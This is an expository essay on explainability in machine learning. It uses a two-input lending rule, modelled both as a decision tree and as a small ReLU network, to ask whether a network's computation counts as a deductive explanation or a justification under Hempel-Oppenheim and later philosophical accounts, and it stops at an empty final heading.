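# Deductive explanation of neural network conclusions, compared with decision trees

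## How a decision tree and a neural network reach a conclusion

Decision trees and neural networks are machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Both take a description of a case, such as a loan application, and return a conclusion, such as approve or decline. A decision tree reaches its conclusion through a sequence of tests, each on one stated property of the case, and a person can read the tests in order. A neural network calculates its conclusion using numbers set during training, none of which can be read as a reason for the conclusion.

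This contrast has given decision trees a reputation for being easy to interpret. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote, "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) quotes this line and then disputes it. Neural networks have the opposite reputation, which includes the claim that a person can deduce a tree's conclusion but not a network's. Whether this claim holds depends on what one wants to deduce. A model small enough to work through by hand shows the alternatives.

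### One lending rule, two models

Suppose a lender approves any applicant who has an income above a set threshold or a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not. The input x1 is 1 if the applicant's income is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. The input x2 is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor and 0 if not. An output of 1 means approve and 0 means decline.

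A decision tree for this rule tests income first, and tests for a guarantor only if it has to:

- If x1 = 1, approve.
- If x1 = 0, test x2.
  - If x2 = 1, approve.
  - If x2 = 0, decline.

Each point where the testing stops is a leaf, and the tests that lead from the top to a leaf form a path.

A network can compute the same rule with one simple ingredient, the function ReLU(z), which returns the larger of z and 0. So ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0. The network first computes two intermediate results, its hidden values, and then combines them:

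h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − h2

These three formulas use nine learned numbers. Each hidden value has a weight for x1, a weight for x2 and a constant to add (the bias). The output has a weight for each hidden value and its own bias. The formulas look short because most of the nine numbers in this example are 1 or 0.

An applicant with a low income and a guarantor is the input (0, 1). In the tree, the test on x1 gives 0, the test on x2 gives 1, and the path ends at approve. In the network, x1 + x2 is 1, so h1 is ReLU(1) = 1, h2 is ReLU(0) = 0, and the output is 1 − 0 = 1. The two models reach the same conclusion for this applicant and for the other three possible inputs.

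| Input (x1, x2) | Path in the tree | Hidden values (h1, h2) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | 0, 0 | 0, decline |
| (0, 1) | x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 1, 0 | 1, approve |
| (1, 0) | x1 = 1 | 1, 0 | 1, approve |
| (1, 1) | x1 = 1 | 2, 1 | 1, approve |

In the table, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden values because the network first adds x1 and x2. Someone who looked only at h1 and h2 could tell that the applicant met exactly one condition but not which one, whereas the path in the tree shows which condition was met.

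### Learning the rule from past loans

So far, the models have copied an existing rule. In practice, the lender has no rule, only records of past loans, and wants a model that approves the people who will repay. Training determines the model, which then runs unchanged on new cases. Engineers call this second step "inference", which is confusing here because part of the dispute is whether a network infers anything in the logician's sense.

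Suppose the lender has eight records. Four borrowers had a high income, one of them with a guarantor, and all four repaid. Two had a low income and a guarantor, and both repaid. The remaining two had a low income and no guarantor, and both defaulted.

A tree-learning program looks for the test that best sorts these records into groups with a single outcome. A common measure is Gini impurity, which for a group with a share p of repaid loans equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)². It is 0 when every loan in the group had the same outcome and 0.5 when exactly half were repaid. All eight loans together score 0.375. Splitting on income gives a pure group of four and an evenly mixed group of four, for a weighted average of 0.25. Splitting on guarantors gives a pure group of three and a group of five with two defaults, for an average of 0.30. Income has the lower average, so it becomes the first test. Within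 the low-income group, a split on guarantors separates the outcomes perfectly, so the program stops with the tree above. With raw incomes in place of x1, the program would have compared different thresholds in the same way. It chooses each test without considering later ones and never revisits a choice, because finding the best possible tree is computationally very hard.

Training a network adjusts its weights rather than choosing tests. An engineer fixes the shape of the formula in advance and starts the weights at more or less arbitrary values. The engineer then runs the network on the records and measures how far its outputs are from the recorded outcomes. The training program slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

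Suppose eight of the nine numbers already have the values given earlier, but the output's weight on h2 is −0.5 when it should be −1. For the borrower with both a high income and a guarantor, the hidden values are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 instead of the recorded 1. The squared error is 0.25. Its slope with respect to this weight is 1, so lowering the weight slightly lowers the squared error by about the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −0.6, the output falls to 1.4 and the squared error falls to 0.16. Further steps move the weight closer to −1.

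Real training adjusts all the weights at once, which makes them hard to interpret. The same borrower's error would also lower the weight on h1 from 1 to 0.8, and that change alone would lower the output for the low-income applicant with a guarantor from 1 to 0.8. Later steps have to correct this. Each weight ends up as a compromise among many records, whereas a leaf of a tree depends on the records that reach it and the few splits above it.

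Neural networks are useful when the relevant properties are hard to name in advance, as in images or text, but they are unnecessary for a rule with two conditions. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes its aim as an automated search for a function that approximates the unknown function behind the data. The search has a chance of succeeding because sufficiently large networks can approximate a very broad range of functions.

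Even a modest neural network for classifying images has millions of weights. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and biases together), according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Some designs use only part of the network at a time. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its Mistral Large 4, of which 52 billion are active. If a person did one multiplication for each active parameter, at a rate of one per second, they would still need more than 1,600 years to trace how the model processes a single fragment of text.

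### Deduction and induction in the lender's office

A deduction is an inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Logicians call such an argument valid, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* notes that validity does not require true premises. For example, it is valid to infer that all toasters are time-travel devices from the false premises that all toasters are made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device. A sound argument is a valid one with true premises, so its conclusion is also true.

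The lender can construct a sound argument about the model:

- The model approves every applicant with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.
- This applicant has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.
- Therefore the model approves this applicant.

The lender can also construct a valid argument about the applicant:

- Every borrower with a guarantor repays.
- This applicant has a guarantor.
- Therefore this applicant will repay.

This argument is also valid, but if any guaranteed borrower ever defaults, its first premise is false and the argument is unsound. The conclusion might still be true by luck.

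The lender's records don't support that opening premise. They show only that three past borrowers had a guarantor and that all three repaid. Concluding from this that the new applicant will repay takes induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In the simplest pattern, which Henderson gives in *The Problem of Induction*, all observed instances of A have been B, and one infers that the next A will be B. The premises can be true and the conclusion false. Inductive arguments are useful because their conclusions go beyond what the premises contain, but this also makes them invalid in the logician's sense, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains.

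Assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones would close the gap. David Hume argued in 1739 that no reasoning can establish this assumption. Logic alone cannot prove it, because denying it involves no contradiction, and an appeal to its past success takes it for granted. Philosophers have proposed many replies, including that one can at least show the conclusion to be probable. The lender does not have to solve Hume's problem, but does have to notice that the assumption enters during training, for the tree exactly as for the network. For example, the leaf that approves a low-income applicant with a guarantor is based on two loans.

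### Three questions about one approval

Someone who asks the lender to explain an approval might want to know which output follows from the model and the input, why that output came about, or whether it is true of the applicant. People often treat these as one question, but each needs a different kind of answer.

Both models calculate their output, and in both cases the calculation is a deduction. Izza and colleagues, who use the same tree and the same input (0, 1) as an example, write the tree's deduction as a formula stating that, for every possible input, if all the tests on a path hold, the model gives the output at the end of that path. For the network, the premises are its formula, its nine numbers and the input, and the only output that follows by arithmetic is 1. Adding weights makes the derivation longer but no less strict. In this sense, networks are mathematically "fully transparent",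 as *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* grants. Systems that write text usually pick each word by a random draw, but if the draws are counted as part of the input, their output also follows from the premises.

Explaining why a model produced an output is harder, because models that agree on every output can compute it differently. A tree that tests for a guarantor first would approve the same applicant after one test, without considering income. Similarly, the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) gives the same four outputs as the lender's network but uses only one hidden value. That value is above 0 only when the applicant meets neither condition. For the input (0, 1) it is 0, and the approval comes from the constant 1. In these toy networks, a reader can at least attach a meaning to each hidden value; h1, for instance, counts the conditions the applicant meets. This is seldom so easy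 in large networks. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* calls their logic "largely semantically unintelligible", and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies learned features that people cannot readily interpret as the central difficulty of deep learning.

Whether the approval is correct depends on the applicant. If the guarantor turns out to be bankrupt and the borrower defaults, both models were wrong, even though they carried out their tests and arithmetic correctly. A tree's own training records can show this gap between correct computation and a correct prediction. Izza and colleagues give a small tree that predicts from the weather whether people will play tennis, and one of its positive leaves has a confidence of 83.3%. Any case that follows the path to that leaf is certain to get a positive prediction, but the odds that the prediction is right are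 about five to one.

Most people who call a network's conclusions non-deductive are thinking of where its weights came from, which bears on whether the conclusions are correct. Few of them deny that the output follows from the weights and the input. For example, *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) argues that deduction plays no large role in networks because a network learns both its features and the logic for using them, which makes induction the core of its reasoning. This describes training well, but it fails as an argument about the trained network, because the validity of a derivation does not depend on where its premises came from.

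*Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) argues that a neural network forms its function inductively and therefore cannot produce a scientifically valid explanation, which would have to deduce the result from a theory. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) raises a similar concern about networks as scientific models: "Approximation does not entail explanation, and interpolation does not constitute inference." The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), regards some deep learning methods as opaque by design, in contrast to "following a decision tree that would be transparent, even if it might be complex".

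Chesterman's contrast concerns how a decision comes about, and the two models do differ there. Unlike the network, the tree uses intermediate steps whose meaning people fixed before training began. The lender knew what "income above the threshold" meant before any program split on it, but h1 had no such prior meaning. Learning from examples cannot be the difference, because both models came from the same eight loans, and the tree will approve the next low-income applicant with a guarantor on no better evidence than the network has.

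## Whether a network's arithmetic counts as a deductive explanation

The output of the lender's network follows by arithmetic from its weights and the applicant's data. It is less clear that this derivation explains the output, because a valid argument can explain nothing. "The model approved this applicant, therefore the model approved this applicant" is valid. Philosophers of science have long argued over what a deduction needs in order to explain something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern discussion begins with the deductive-nomological model. On this model, to explain a fact is to deduce it from at least one general law and some particular conditions. ("Nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.)

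### Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) starts with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly and then rises. It drops because the glass heats up first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. This account combines particular facts (a glass tube partly full of mercury, the hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the facts and laws entail the drop and the rise.

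The premises of such an argument are the explanans, and the sentence that describes the event is the explanandum. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions:

- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
- The explanans has empirical content, so that observation or experiment could test it, at least in principle.
- The sentences in the explanans are true.

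The last condition is that the premises must be true. If later findings refute one, the account was never a correct explanation, however well the evidence once supported it. Explanation and prediction have the same form, so anyone who knew the premises beforehand could have predicted the event. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out" does not meet this standard, because most blowouts do not overturn cars and the sentence includes no law that covers this one.

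### The lending network's trace as a deduction

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks already meet this standard. Their example is an 18-layer network, trained on 41,479 images, that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. They explain why it put an image in a certain class by deducing the classification from law-like premises and conditions. The premises are the network's weights and architecture, including its connections, and the rule that it picks the most probable class. The conditions are the numbers that encode the image.

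The lending network is small enough to write out in this form. The applicant again has a low income and a guarantor.

General premises:

- L1. For every input, h1 = ReLU(1·x1 + 1·x2 + 0).
- L2. For every input, h2 = ReLU(1·x1 + 1·x2 − 1).
- L3. For every input, output = 1·h1 − 1·h2 + 0.
- L4. Whenever the output is 1, the model approves.

Conditions:

- C1. x1 = 0.
- C2. x2 = 1.

Derivation:

- h1 = ReLU(0 + 1 + 0) = 1, from L1, C1 and C2.
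- h2 = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, from L2, C1 and C2.
- output = 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, from L3.
- The model approves, from L4.

Anyone with the formulas and the application form could have done this derivation before the network ran, so it would also have served as a prediction. It leaves out a premise that Erasmus and colleagues include in the original. They list "the output value c" as part of their information about the image, although c is also the classification they want to explain. The weights would be superfluous if a premise already stated the conclusion. The derivation works without that premise, so the slip is harmless.

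Erasmus and colleagues also argue that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. If a conclusion follows from a law and some observations, it still follows when we replace the law with a hundred laws that jointly entail it. The premises are still law-like, so the longer argument is still a deductive-nomological explanation. Complexity can, however, destroy understanding, which requires both an explanation and some achievement by the person who receives it. On this view, a network with nine billion weights is as explainable as one with nine, but harder to understand.

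The thesis shows that if a short argument is explanatory, a longer one of the same kind can be too. But if L1 to L3 are not law-like, a billion more formulas like them will not be either, and the thesis does not make an argument from such premises explanatory.

Irrelevant premises are also a difficulty for the thesis. Philosophers discuss the case of someone who casts a spell on some salt and then explains that it dissolved because it was hexed and all hexed salt dissolves. Erasmus and colleagues say that irrelevant claims make an explanation worse without defeating it, and that the complexity of accurate networks does not consist of such claims. But some of that complexity is irrelevant to any single output like this one. Because x1 and h2 are both 0 for this applicant, the two weights on x1 and the output's weight on h2 are multiplied by zero. The trace includes these three of the nine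 numbers, although the lender would have approved the applicant whatever their values.

### Whether the premises are laws

Páez objects in *Axe the X in XAI* that a trained network contains no laws. Hempel insisted in his later work that a law cannot be a summary of finitely many particular facts. Páez regards the description of a network as a long conjunction of such facts, such as "the first weight is 1". The network is also built for one purpose, and its features often correspond to nothing outside its data.

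The objection is partly right. L1 covers every input, and earlier in the same chapter Páez describes models as "akin to a law of nature" because they admit infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. For the lending network, a four-row table could replace L1, and Hempel would not have counted such a table as a law. Nobody could write out that table for a network that takes photographs as input. L1 is also defective because it refers to one particular thing, the lender's network, and Hempel wanted laws that name no particulars. His opening examples with Oppenheim were less strict, since they include Galileo's law of free fall near the earth's surface, which mentions a particular planet. Physicists can derive that law from Newton's laws together with the earth's mass and radius.

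A similar repair is possible for the network. The general premise can state how any computer that runs this program turns any weights and any input into an output. The nine numbers then count as conditions, along with x1 and x2, as Páez thinks they should. The difficulty is then meeting the requirement of empirical content. If the general premise only defines what it means to run the program correctly, it is mathematics, and no experiment could refute it. To explain what happened in the lender's office, the argument also needs the premise that the lender's computer ran the program correctly. That premise is testable and usually true, but it is a claim about the reliability of a machine and hardly a law about lending.

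Whether a network's arithmetic counts as a deductive explanation therefore depends on how strictly we define a law. Erasmus and colleagues accept any "law-like proposition", but Hempel wanted more. Under the stricter definition, the decision tree doesn't give a deductive explanation either, because "This tree approves every applicant with a high income" describes a single tree that a program built from eight loans. It is hard to see what definition of a law would include the tree's rules and exclude the network's formulas.

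### Whether anyone can check the weights

Páez's second objection is that nobody can verify which weights a network uses, so nobody can know that an explanation citing them is true. He bases this on identifiability. A model is identifiable if a large enough training set could rule out every setting of its parameters except one. Neural networks are usually not identifiable. Swapping h1 and h2 in the lending network, along with their weights, gives a different setting with exactly the same outputs. The previous section's shorter formula, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), also gives those outputs. A person who saw only applications and decisions could never tell which of these the lender was using.

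The lender can tell by opening the file. Páez goes from the claim that weights are hard to infer from data to the claim that they are hard to read when one already has them, but the first does not support the second. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) assume instead that researchers trying to recover the steps inside trained networks know a model's weights and architecture and can compute its output for any input.

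Páez's point does hold for outsiders. An applicant who receives a rejection letter cannot check the premises, and neither can a company that rents access to a commercial model whose developer keeps the weights secret. But a lender could also keep a decision tree secret.

Páez's remaining complaint is that a network offers "no clear sequence of 'decisions' to follow". The trace does have a clear order, since the hidden values are computed before the output, but its steps don't answer questions fixed in advance, as a tree's do. Páez attributes this to nonlinearity, which means that the effect of one input depends on the others, so that no single law-like statement can connect inputs to outputs. But the tree is nonlinear in the same sense, because having a guarantor changes the outcome for an applicant with a low income and makes no difference to one with a high income. Hempel and Oppenheim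 also don't require a single law, since their schema allows any number. A network's derivation is still valid without the tree's questions, although their absence makes it hard to understand, as Erasmus and colleagues concede.

Páez argues that the claim that opaque networks are scientifically explainable is either false or trivial. It is false if it means that someone can always state a true account of what produced the output, and trivial if it means only that something produced it. Anyone with the weights can state such an account, so for them the claim isn't false. The objection that it is trivial is stronger. In testing, the mammogram network agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time when it sorted images into four grades, but a trace of the network's arithmetic exists for the other 23% too and is just as valid.

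A deduction can also meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions without explaining its conclusion. If the lending network's output is 0, then L1 to L3 entail that the applicant has a low income and no guarantor. This argument uses the same general premises as the forward derivation, but the refusal does not explain why the applicant earns so little. Critics have used such examples against the deductive-nomological model for decades, and Páez notes that philosophers now regard the model as being of only historical interest. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge the problem and allow that a causal account might handle it better.

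They also apply two causal accounts of explanation to networks, treating the nodes and layers as parts of a mechanism. Páez replies that the process is mathematical, so talk of one layer acting on another is only an analogy. This seems too hasty, because the machine that evaluates the equation works causally, even though the equation itself has no causes. The weights of a running network are physical states of a computer's memory, and an engineer who overwrites one can observe whether the output changes.

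### What learning from examples rules out

In *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Lars Holmberg objects that an inductively trained network cannot produce a scientifically valid explanation. In his account, a deductive-nomological explanation starts from a theory, builds a model of the phenomenon from that theory and derives at least one law that observations could refute. An algorithm can be part of that model when engineers choose it because a theory recommends it. A neural network instead gets its function from data and labels, so there is no theory behind it from which to deduce anything.

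One of Holmberg's test images helps to locate the error. A standard image classifier, whose thousand classes do not include "horse", labelled a horse as a Great Dane. No law about animals could explain why that horse is a Great Dane, because it is not one. But the network's weights and the pixels entail the output "Great Dane" without any premise about horses or dogs. The question in Holmberg's first figure, why an image is classified as a tiger, can be about the animal or about the program. His argument succeeds for the animal, because training does not guarantee true general premises from which to deduce what the animal is. What might justify believing such an output is a separate question.

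Applied to the program, the argument wrongly requires the theory to be inside the thing being explained. A physicist can explain why the mercury in a thermometer dropped, even though the thermometer contains no theory of heat. An engineer can likewise derive a network's output even if the network contains no theory.

### Many premises for few conclusions

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, grants that networks are explainable in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, whatever their size. He turns to a rival account by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who held that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with gaps and instructions for filling them. Newtonian mechanics has gaps for masses, positions and velocities, and a physicist can fill them in different ways to derive the orbits of planets, the flight of a cannonball and the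 tides. A set of patterns unifies better if it covers more kinds of phenomena, uses fewer kinds of premises and has stricter instructions for filling the gaps.

On this account, explanation comes in degrees, and complexity reduces it. Prasetya grants that the mammogram network has strict instructions, since its gaps accept only numbers that encode an image. But the network covers only images of breast tissue, and its premises include all its weights, which number more than 11 million in the standard version of its architecture. Joining the premises with "and" into a single one would not help. Prasetya concludes that networks give no unifying explanations. His remark that such models typically serve specific tasks is now dated, since one language model can translate a contract, write a program and discuss a diagnosis. But language models gained that range by adding billions of weights, so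 they have even more premises.

A defender of networks could answer that Prasetya counts the wrong thing. Kitcher counts patterns, and the layers of a network largely repeat one pattern: multiply by weights, add, apply a simple function such as ReLU. If the weights are among the fillings, this pattern covers loans, mammograms and text. But the filling instructions then exclude almost nothing, because someone free to choose any weights can derive nearly any output from any input. A pattern that would have fitted every possible outcome does not unify the actual ones, so I think Prasetya's conclusion survives.

 

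Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, give two replies. The first is that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, only a less impressive one. They point out that Kitcher held that all explanation is, in a certain sense, deductive. But Kitcher's account favours the set of patterns that best unifies what scientists accept. If any set with a little unifying power will do, the account excludes very little and again counts the hexed salt derivation as an explanation.

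The second reply is that unification belongs to theories, not single explanations, and that the study of AI has unifying theories. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step, trains many kinds of network. The mammogram network's architecture can also sort everyday photographs into 1,000 categories. This is a fair description of the field, but none of these shared facts entails how a network will grade a particular mammogram. Two networks with the same architecture and training method can grade it differently because their weights differ.

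Prasetya leaves open one solution, finding a smaller set of principles behind the weights. This is easy in the lending network. Whenever x1 + x2 is at least 1, h1 equals x1 + x2 and h2 equals x1 + x2 − 1, so the output is their difference, which is 1. This argument covers all three kinds of approved applicant. It also shows that h2 cancels the surplus when an applicant meets both conditions. The trace for the applicant with only a guarantor does not show this, because h2 is 0 there.

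Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), treats unification and the use of general laws as virtues that an explanation can have to varying degrees. This fits Erasmus and colleagues' distinction between an explanation and a good explanation. It also makes their conclusion modest, because a trace can qualify as an explanation while scoring badly on nearly everything people want from one.

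### A proof too long to survey

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that if a network f turns the input x into the output y, the trace of the computation is a formal proof that f(x) = y. Every network has such a proof for every input, and they call it the "straightforward explanation". They say it is typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They want explanations that use the features a network has learned and whose steps match the network's own.

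They compare explanationless predictions to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The trace of a large network has a similar effect on a reader, even though it hides nothing. The reader learns that the output for x is y, but learns almost nothing about the output for a slightly different x without redoing all the arithmetic. Páez draws on philosophers who equate understanding with the ability to answer such what-if questions correctly. By that test, a reader gains understanding from the short argument about x1 + x2 but not from the trace of a large network.

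The usual term for this condition, opacity, comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of the process that matter for judging its result. Opacity can therefore change. The lending network is opaque to someone who has never seen its formulas, but it becomes transparent once that person has worked through them. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements.

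Large networks come close to this because of their size. A network with only a billion weights typically needs about two billion operations per pass, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. At one operation per second, that would take about 63 years. Each operation can be inspected and is simple enough for a schoolchild, but nobody will inspect them all.

Mathematicians met a similar situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their proof reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations, which a computer checked. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was a new kind of proof. Mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read through it and verify it. Nobody could do this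 for the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence that the computer worked. Paul Teller replied that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof. Erasmus and colleagues similarly hold that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand without making it any less an explanation.

A network's trace explains less than Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem. Their readers could follow the argument that reduced the theorem to a list of cases, and they knew that each check showed that a certain configuration could not occur in a smallest counterexample. A network's trace has no higher-level argument of this kind, so a reader who verified one of its multiplications would still not know what that multiplication was for.

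*Explainability Through Systematicity* distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is mechanistically opaque when its inner workings are hard to understand. Its outputs are rationally opaque when people cannot tell how an output was derived and why they should accept it. Following the network's arithmetic step by step would not remove rational opacity, because the steps contain no reasons to think the output is true.

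### When the system departs from the formula

The deduction so far covers a fixed function, but the systems people use add other parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model, which returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), from a language model system, which uses those probabilities to produce text. Even the simplest system needs a rule for choosing a token, and many choose at random in proportion to the probabilities.

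If the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "decline" 0.3, and the system draws "decline", the trace proves that "decline" had a probability of 0.3, but nothing about the model proves that the system would write it. Adding the draw to the premises restores the deduction, but only if an engineer recorded it. Without that record, the natural alternative is Hempel's model for statistical explanation, which requires that the premises make the event highly probable. A probability of 0.3 fails that requirement, so the word that the applicant reads has neither kind of explanation. Páez is right that a trained model "does not behave stochastically", but the product built around it often does. More elaborate systems also run searches or call other models, and deducing their output requires the results of those steps as premises.

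A system that always picks the most probable token avoids the random draw, but its output can still vary. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real machines keep more digits in their sums, but networks add thousands of terms at a time. The chips that run them split these sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many other requests the system is handling.

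The differences are usually tiny and harmless. They matter when two options are almost tied, because a change in the last digit can reverse their order. In generated text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change the rest of an answer to the same question.

Hempel and Oppenheim require the premises of an explanation to be true, but the exact formula for a network describes an ideal calculation, and the machine performs a slightly different one. To explain a particular run, the premises must also include the rounding rules and the order of the additions. The output then follows by strict deduction. An engineer who later recomputes the output on other hardware may be deriving the result of a different calculation.

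The lending network avoids these problems because its values are small whole numbers, which computers store exactly. Large networks do not avoid them, and in this respect they differ from decision trees. A tree only compares each stored value with a threshold, so it has no long sums for a machine to reorder.

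## The difference between explaining an output and justifying it

Anyone with the weights can derive a network's output, but the lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay. A sceptic can accept every step of the derivation and still refuse to rely on the network. The argument goes like this:

1. A conclusion is legitimate only if it follows from stated reasons by steps that a person can check.
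2. A neural network offers no stated reasons and no such steps.
3. Therefore, a neural network's conclusions are not legitimate.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 2 is false if "the conclusion" means the output, because the trace derives the output by arithmetic. The premise is true if "the conclusion" means that the applicant will repay, because the trace contains no statement about borrowers. The sceptic presumably means the claim about the applicant, since few people doubt that a computer can do the arithmetic.

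The demand for stated reasons is very strict for that claim. If "follows" means "is logically entailed", a prediction about a borrower meets this demand only if someone knows a true general law about borrowers. A loan officer with thirty years' experience can't state such a law, and the decision tree doesn't contain one either. The sceptic would have to reject the officer's and the tree's predictions along with the network's.

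The sceptic could ask only that the stated reasons support the conclusion well, without guaranteeing it. This demand is reasonable but leaves open what counts as a reason. Much of the dispute is about whether the reasons must come from inside the model or whether evidence of its past performance is enough.

### Causes of an output and reasons to believe it

*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a paper in which the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that explaining how a neural network produced an output is different from justifying that output. People who ask for an interpretable system may want to understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it or the justification for it. Describing the inner workings explains what caused the output, but in a neural network the causal process "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations". Krishnan compares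 this to asking people why they gave a certain answer and hearing how their neurons fired. Their account could be complete and accurate without giving the listener any reason to think the answer was right.

The lending network approves a low-income applicant with a guarantor because the weight on x2 is 1, which makes h1 equal to 1. If the lender had trained the network on forged records and ended up with the same weights, this causal explanation would be the same, so it can't show that guarantors make repayment more likely.

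A causal account can still give a reason for doubt. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) retells a probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network sorted them by the weather. It would have scored well on more photographs from those two days, but an engineer who discovered that its output depended on the sky would have had good reason to stop trusting it. Krishnan's argument is compatible with this, since she treats interpretability as one of several ways to make systems trustworthy.

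Some explanations do give reasons. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) quotes the computer scientist William Swartout, who defined a justification as an explanation of why a system's actions are "reasonable in terms of principles of the domain". A justification for approving a loan might be that a guarantor has a legal duty to pay if the borrower does not, so the lender will probably get its money back. This relies on knowledge of how lending works, which a reader could not recognise in the network's nine numbers.

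### Networks in discovery and in justification

Scientists can often avoid the problem by not relying on the network for reasons. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that opacity is harmless when scientists can verify an output independently, but becomes a problem when they treat the output itself as a claim in need of justification. Philosophers of science have long made a similar distinction between the context of discovery, in which researchers look for promising ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is correct. Duede gives two examples of networks that contributed only to discovery.

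One example comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometric properties were related to an algebraic property called the signature, but nobody knew how. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties. Its accuracy was about 78%, well above chance, so a relationship probably existed. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each geometric property and found that three mattered most. Using these three, the mathematicians formulated a conjecture, constructed knots that violated it, revised it and proved the revised version. The network doesn't appear in the proof, so a reader can check the proof without any opinion about how the network works.

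The other example is predicting where the aftershocks of a large earthquake will occur. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and a trained network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three measures related to stress, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. These measures could then become part of a better theory.

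The earthquake example is less clear-cut than the knot example, where a proof settles the claim. The three quantities explain what the network predicts, but only further evidence can show that they explain aftershocks. A revised theory of aftershocks needs its own record of successful predictions.

The lender's use of a network differs from both examples because the lender pays out the money based on the output, and nobody goes on to prove that the applicant will repay. Duede holds that justifying an output used as a final result requires evaluating the process that produced it, which opacity prevents.

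In the unpublished draft *Imagine This*, Carter (2024) replies that scientists can sometimes rely on an opaque network even for the final result. Carter starts from an analogy with imagination. Someone who wants to know whether a couch will fit through a doorway can picture moving it. Unlike a daydream about couches, a mental picture that reflects the actual sizes of the couch and doorway can justify the belief that the couch will fit, even if the person has no idea how imagination works.

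Carter thinks physical laws can constrain networks in a similar way. Developers of physics-informed neural networks build known laws into the model, either as hard constraints, which the model must satisfy, or as soft constraints, which add a penalty to the training error when an output violates a law.

How much a constraint justifies depends on how many answers it rules out. Suppose a network predicts how 100 joules of heat will divide between two metal blocks, and a hard constraint makes the two amounts add up to 100. The network could still answer 50 and 50, or 90 and 10. A scientist can be sure of the total without looking inside the network, but has no new reason to believe the split. A soft constraint doesn't guarantee the total, because training balances the penalty for violating it against other errors.

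Sometimes the laws and starting conditions allow only one answer. A scientist can then check the network's answer by substituting it into the equations. This check justifies the answer, and the network only supplies a candidate, as it did for the knots.

Carter also claims that constraints make a network more transparent, partly because developers can choose its weights. But the passage Carter quotes in support is about the weights that balance the penalty against the other training errors. Training still determines the weights on the network's connections. Lending also has no law comparable to the conservation of energy. A lender could require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's chances, but a network could meet this requirement and still approve many people who default.

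### Reliability as a justification

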